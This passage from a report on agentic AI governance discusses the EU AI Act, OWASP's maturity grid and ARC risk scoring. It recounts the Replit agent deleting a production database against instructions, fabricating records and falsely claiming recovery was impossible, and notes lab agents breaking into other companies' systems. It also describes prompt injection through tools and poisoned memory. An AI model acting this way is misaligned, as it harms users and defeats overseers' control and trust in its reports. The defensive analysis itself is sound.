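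The paper's claim about autonomy is wrong. The AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST's framework uses the same phrase. An annex to the Act also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The paper also wrongly lists the Take It Down Act, a federal statute, among state laws.

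*State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* correctly states that the AI Act has no separate category for agents, but a law can cover a technology without naming it. DORA, for example, clearly applies to the bank's agents, although it doesn't mention agents.

However, it was legally unclear whether the AI Act covered some agents. Its definition refers to systems that generate "outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In November 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this might not capture an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). If an action isn't an output, a system that mainly acts might fall outside the Act.

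The Commission has since said in an online answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents" (quoted in Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*). According to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the reasoning is that agents typically combine a general-purpose model with some kind of interface, which makes them AI systems.

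The Commission's answer is guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. But the Commission seems to have the better argument. When an agent calls a tool, the model generates the request as text. It would be odd for that text to count as an output when a person reads it but not when software carries out the request.

A better criticism is that the rules cover agents without dealing with what makes them risky. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* concludes that an assessment of an agent against the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will only be partial, and recommends adding OWASP's guidance or another framework written for agents. It bases this partly on the age of the binding frameworks it examined, which all date from before agents became common or from when they emerged. Age alone doesn't prove much, because an old duty to keep systems secure can still be a good one. The taxonomy's comparison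 of what each framework covers is more useful evidence.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that no framework requires security certification for MCP servers. Under DORA, the bank would manage its suppliers largely through contracts, but a developer can download a free MCP server from a stranger without a contract. The bank would still be responsible for the risk and would have to decide for itself how to check the code.

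The AI Act also sorts systems mainly by purpose. A simple model that scores loan applicants is high-risk, while an agent that can read and change thousands of customer accounts may only have to disclose that it is AI. The Act's detailed requirements for human oversight and cybersecurity apply to the loan model but not to the agent. In regulated sectors, other laws often fill this gap, but companies elsewhere may have to rely on voluntary guidance such as OWASP's.

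The first test of how far the AI Act reaches concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other companies' systems. Euronews reported on the case in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026). The EU's AI Office has opened an investigation, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The outcome may have little bearing on the bank's agent. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system when the same company or group develops both the system and its model. The bank uses someone else's model, so it would normally answer to national authorities.

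## Judging whether an agent is adequately governed

A company can comply with every law that applies to its agent and still be unable to control it. The bank in the earlier example might be ready to report an incident within four hours but have no quick way to stop its agent from causing one. Before a company lets an agent run, it needs to compare what the agent can do with how well its staff can oversee it.

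OWASP's descriptions of the 2025 edition don't include its conclusions or recommendations on governance, so they don't show how prescriptive it was. The 2026 edition added a maturity model for judging whether an agent is adequately governed.

### The maturity model

The 2026 edition's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model sorts agents by kind into nine adoption tiers and organisations into five governance maturity levels. Press accounts often give a shorter version. For example, Infosecurity Magazine lists only the tiers up to AT5 and the levels up to 3.

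| Tier | Kind of agent |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, under the vendor's full control |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up on a low-code platform and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code on a computer or in the cloud |
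| AT5 | An in-house agent whose identity, tools and limits the organisation controls |
| AT6 | An in-house agent that connects to outside tools |
| AT7–AT8 | Multi-agent and federated systems |

Claude Code would be AT4. The bank's customer-service agent is AT5, because the bank built it and controls its tools, even though another company supplies the model.

The tiers mostly progress from simple products to complex systems, but AT0 describes whether the organisation knows about an agent. A developer's unapproved copy of Claude Code would therefore be both AT0 and AT4, and could do far more harm than an approved AT3 agent. When a company discovers shadow AI, it should probably assess the agent under the tier it would have had with approval.

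The governance levels describe what the organisation has in place:

| Level | Typical practices |
|---|---|
| 0: Unaware and ad hoc | No policies for agents and very little logging. Staff handle an agent's failure like any other IT incident. |
| 1: Experimentation without guardrails | Pilot projects run under general AI policies, with occasional red teaming. Nobody has set limits on autonomy, and responsibility is unclear. |
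| 2: Policy-defined, human in the loop | Policies link each use to the relevant laws, a named person is responsible, and people approve high-impact decisions. Logs exist, but monitoring is periodic. |
| 3: Integrated, continuous oversight | Staff can watch agents live and pause them with a kill switch. Software enforces the policies, which are stricter for riskier work. |
| 4: Adaptive governance | The organisation keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and laws change. |

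The description of level 4 comes from VPNCentral, which also uses milder names for levels 1 and 2, "initial awareness" and "managed governance".

A company may have practices from several levels. For example, it may have a kill switch but no named owner. The cautious approach is to claim a level only when the company has everything in that level and the levels below it.

Level 3 can require a lot of engineering. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for governing agents continuously. It checks connections between components even inside the company's own network, applies policies automatically and analyses the agents' behaviour. Lambros later co-led the 2026 edition, so the design gives some idea of what Level 3 may involve there. A small company that only uses a vendor's built-in assistant has little reason to build anything like this.

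The model combines the tiers and levels in a grid of 45 cells, with labels from well governed to "do not deploy". In the version that Fogel presented in June 2026, green means that governance matches the agent, yellow means that the security and governance teams may not have full oversight, and red means that the organisation lacks the governance the agent needs. Fogel advised against operating in the red cells.

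OWASP has already labelled the grid's 45 cells, so a company only has to find the one that matches each agent workflow. It is harder to know which agents to look up. Help Net Security cites IBM data from the 2026 edition showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI. Even a company with such a policy may have an incomplete list, and it can't use the grid to assess agents it hasn't found.

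Companies also choose their own level, and they may rate themselves too highly. SourceSecurity's *AI governance gap* describes research by the vendor Cequence Security in which nearly every enterprise believed its agents had suitable permissions, but only a third had checked. Cequence benefits from this finding because it sells security for agents, but self-assessments are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

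In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme notes that two organisations could claim level 3 and be placed in the same cell, even if one relied on its own staff's word and the other had been independently tested. He proposes recording the evidence behind each claim, much as auditors distinguish describing a company's controls from testing whether they worked over time. He partly relies on the old August 2026 date for the EU's high-risk rules, but his objection doesn't depend on it. The bank could start with a drill in which staff try to stop the agent and time how long it takes.

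### Example: an in-house agent with outside tools

Suppose the bank connects its customer-service agent to another company's address-checking service through MCP, which moves the agent from AT5 to AT6. The bank is at level 1. It has a general AI policy and once hired a red team, but nobody has decided which actions need a person's approval. Under the model, an AT6 agent at level 1 is a critical gap, so the bank should not run the agent as it is.

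In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker manipulates a GitHub tool so that its output suggests further actions. The agent follows these suggestions using its own credentials, which can expose or delete a company's code. The address service could mislead the bank's agent in the same way, for instance by adding an instruction to change other customers' addresses. At level 1, the bank might only find out when those customers complained.

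According to the 2026 edition, the bank can either improve its governance or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are good enough.

To reach level 2, the bank would name an owner for the agent, require approval for high-impact actions and keep proper logs. But periodic monitoring could miss a compromised address service for days, so level 3 requires continuous oversight. Infosecurity Magazine reports that strengthening traditional security measures is not enough, because agents work at machine speed. The bank would need a record of the agent's normal behaviour so that software could spot unusual activity and contain it immediately. It would also give the agent short-lived credentials, and use cryptographic proof of its identity so that staff could trace each action.

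The bank could cut the agent's permissions by disconnecting the address service, or cut its autonomy by having it propose address changes for an employee to make. This is much quicker and usually cheaper. It is also close to the Five Eyes guidance, which Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarises as starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents only the access they need and assuming that they may behave unexpectedly. Excessive agency has moved up in OWASP's latest LLM list, which is another sign that experts see permissions as a major part of the problem.

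The restrictions also make the agent less useful, and if they are too tight, employees may go back to tools the bank doesn't know about. Sotiropoulos made a related point when the model came out, saying that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability".

The grid doesn't work very well for the second remedy, because its tiers depend mainly on how an organisation builds and connects an agent and only slightly on the agent's permissions. If the bank kept the address service but stopped the agent from changing any records, the agent would be much safer but still AT6. The bank would have to disconnect the service to return the agent to AT5, and would then need to check whether level 1 was enough for that tier. A company that cuts an agent's permissions without changing its tier has to judge for itself whether its controls are now sufficient.

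It makes sense for the bank to cut the agent's permissions first, because restrictions can take effect the same day, while better monitoring may take months. The bank can then restore permissions one at a time as its governance improves.

### When a person needs to approve an action

A level 2 organisation requires approval for high-impact decisions, but it still has to decide which decisions count as high-impact. Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" can help. Under Meta's rule, an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally needs a person's approval.

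This particular attack needs all three properties, because untrusted content must first steer the agent, which then has to collect private data and send it out.

The bank's agent seems to break Meta's rule even before the bank adds the address service. It can look up accounts, read messages from anyone who contacts the bank, and send replies. A person could approve every reply, but then there would be little point in having the agent.

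A better option is to have ordinary software outside the model restrict the agent's access in each conversation to the logged-in customer's account. The agent would still have access to private data, but an attacker who fooled it would get only their own.

The address service undermines this protection because it can put untrusted text into an honest customer's conversation, and the agent sends data back to it. That conversation then has all three properties, and the private data in it belongs to someone other than the attacker. The bank could fix this by having ordinary software send the service only the address and accept only a correctly formatted address in return. The bank would then have less need for a person to approve each lookup.

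Human approval can also fail. Sotiropoulos describes a scenario in which an attacker plants false information in an AI assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance employee that a payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The employee gave the required approval but relied on the agent for the facts. Approval works better when the employee can see the payment details and the supplier's records without going through the agent.

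Both rules are also mainly about data theft, but an agent can do serious damage without reading anything untrusted or sending anything out, as the Replit incident shows.

### The Replit incident and the case for joining safety and security

The Replit agent deleted the live production database with no attacker involved, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. According to Help Net Security, it also made up thousands of fictional records and falsely reported that the database could not be restored. Sotiropoulos says the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself.

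The 2026 edition argues that companies can no longer separate safety from security once an agent can act on live systems. Companies have often treated this kind of failure as a safety problem, in which a system causes harm on its own, while security teams dealt with attackers. But the agent could delete the database because it had permission to do so, and an attacker could have used the same permission through prompt injection. Cyber Security News describes this more generally as one over-permissive design choice creating both a safety flaw and a security gap.

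The argument is convincing about limiting damage. If the agent had only been able to read the production database, neither its own mistake nor a prompt injection could have made it delete anything there. A test copy of the database would also have helped in both cases. The instruction to change nothing was much weaker protection, because it depended on the agent following it.

Shared logs and incident response also make sense, because when a database disappears, staff may not know at first whether a malfunction or an attack caused it. If they assume a malfunction, they may restore the data while an attacker still has access. Fogel recommends that safety and security teams use compatible records and response plans to avoid such misdiagnoses. The Replit agent's false claim about recovery is another reason to keep logs that don't depend on what an agent reports.

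But the two kinds of failure have different causes, and preventing them can take different skills. The Replit agent received no malicious prompt, so a filter for such prompts would not have stopped it. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen credential, which better testing of the agent's behaviour would not have prevented. Help Net Security says the 2026 edition concludes that safety and security "can no longer live in separate teams". The evidence better supports shared permissions, logs and response plans, which separate teams could also manage if they worked closely together.

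The incident also suggests that a higher governance level doesn't always protect better. A kill switch is a level 3 control, but a single command can delete a database before anyone has time to use the switch. Requiring a person to approve the deletion, which is a level 2 control, would have been more useful. So would removing the agent's permission to delete the database, which a company can do at any level. The 2026 edition does recommend automatic controls for highly autonomous agents that could block a deletion. These include circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it crosses a set limit, and checks that apply fixed rules.

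### A simple rule or a detailed score

The model is meant to make decisions easier. Sotiropoulos said at the launch that frequent new guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on busy teams, until they can no longer use it. He suggested that a company find its most advanced agents, start with the riskiest work, and decide in each case whether to invest in better controls or restrict the agent.

The grid's simplicity is a strong argument for using the model as a starting point. A security team can understand it in a few minutes and use it to explain to executives why a project has to wait. More detailed guidance may be more accurate, but it won't help if nobody has time to apply it. But because the grid is so simple, two in-house agents can share a tier even if one books meeting rooms and the other moves money.

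There is also no published test of whether organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents, or whether red cells have more incidents than green ones. The model only came out in June 2026, but time alone may not produce such a test. OWASP has a much older maturity model for software security, SAMM, whose *Benchmark Report* had data from only 30 assessments, mostly of global multinationals. The report found that a lack of clear measures made it hard to tell how effective security spending was. A similar study of agents would need companies to share their levels and their incidents, and many would be reluctant to share either.

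OWASP set up an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 to connect academic work with practical experience, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Testing the maturity model would be a good project for the council. Until someone tests it, the labels are expert judgements about which combinations look dangerous.

A company that wants more detail about an agent can use a scoring method published in July 2026. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

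- **Independence and influence:** autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions build on each other, and its control over other agents.
- **Actions and damage:** what it may do, how many systems it can reach, how many people a failure would affect, and whether people can undo its actions.
- **Data:** how sensitive the data is, what the agent remembers, whether it can combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, and how data can leave the system.

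A single score of 3 makes the whole agent high-risk. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging wouldn't hide a serious danger. An agent whose highest score is 2 is medium-risk, and one with only 1s is low-risk unless its autonomy raises the result. They also calculate the average, supposedly to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but under their published rules it never changes the rating.

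ARC covers some dangers that the two approval rules miss. Its assessment includes whether people can reverse an agent's actions, which matters when an agent can delete a database. Its recommended controls also depend on the risk. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, medium-risk ones need measures such as kill switches, and high-risk ones may need validation by a third party.

The bank's agent would be high-risk even before the bank connected the address service, because it handles regulated data and serves the public. Adding the service would raise the agent's score for system reach but leave the overall result unchanged. Under OWASP's model, the agent would move from AT5 to AT6, but ARC would show the bank which features made the agent risky and which of them it might be able to remove.

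ARC assesses the agent, while OWASP's grid also considers whether the organisation can manage it. The bank could use the grid to decide whether to stop the agent, then ARC's twelve scores to decide what to restrict. Liu and colleagues only illustrate their method with an example, so ARC doesn't yet offer better evidence than OWASP's model that its ratings predict incidents.
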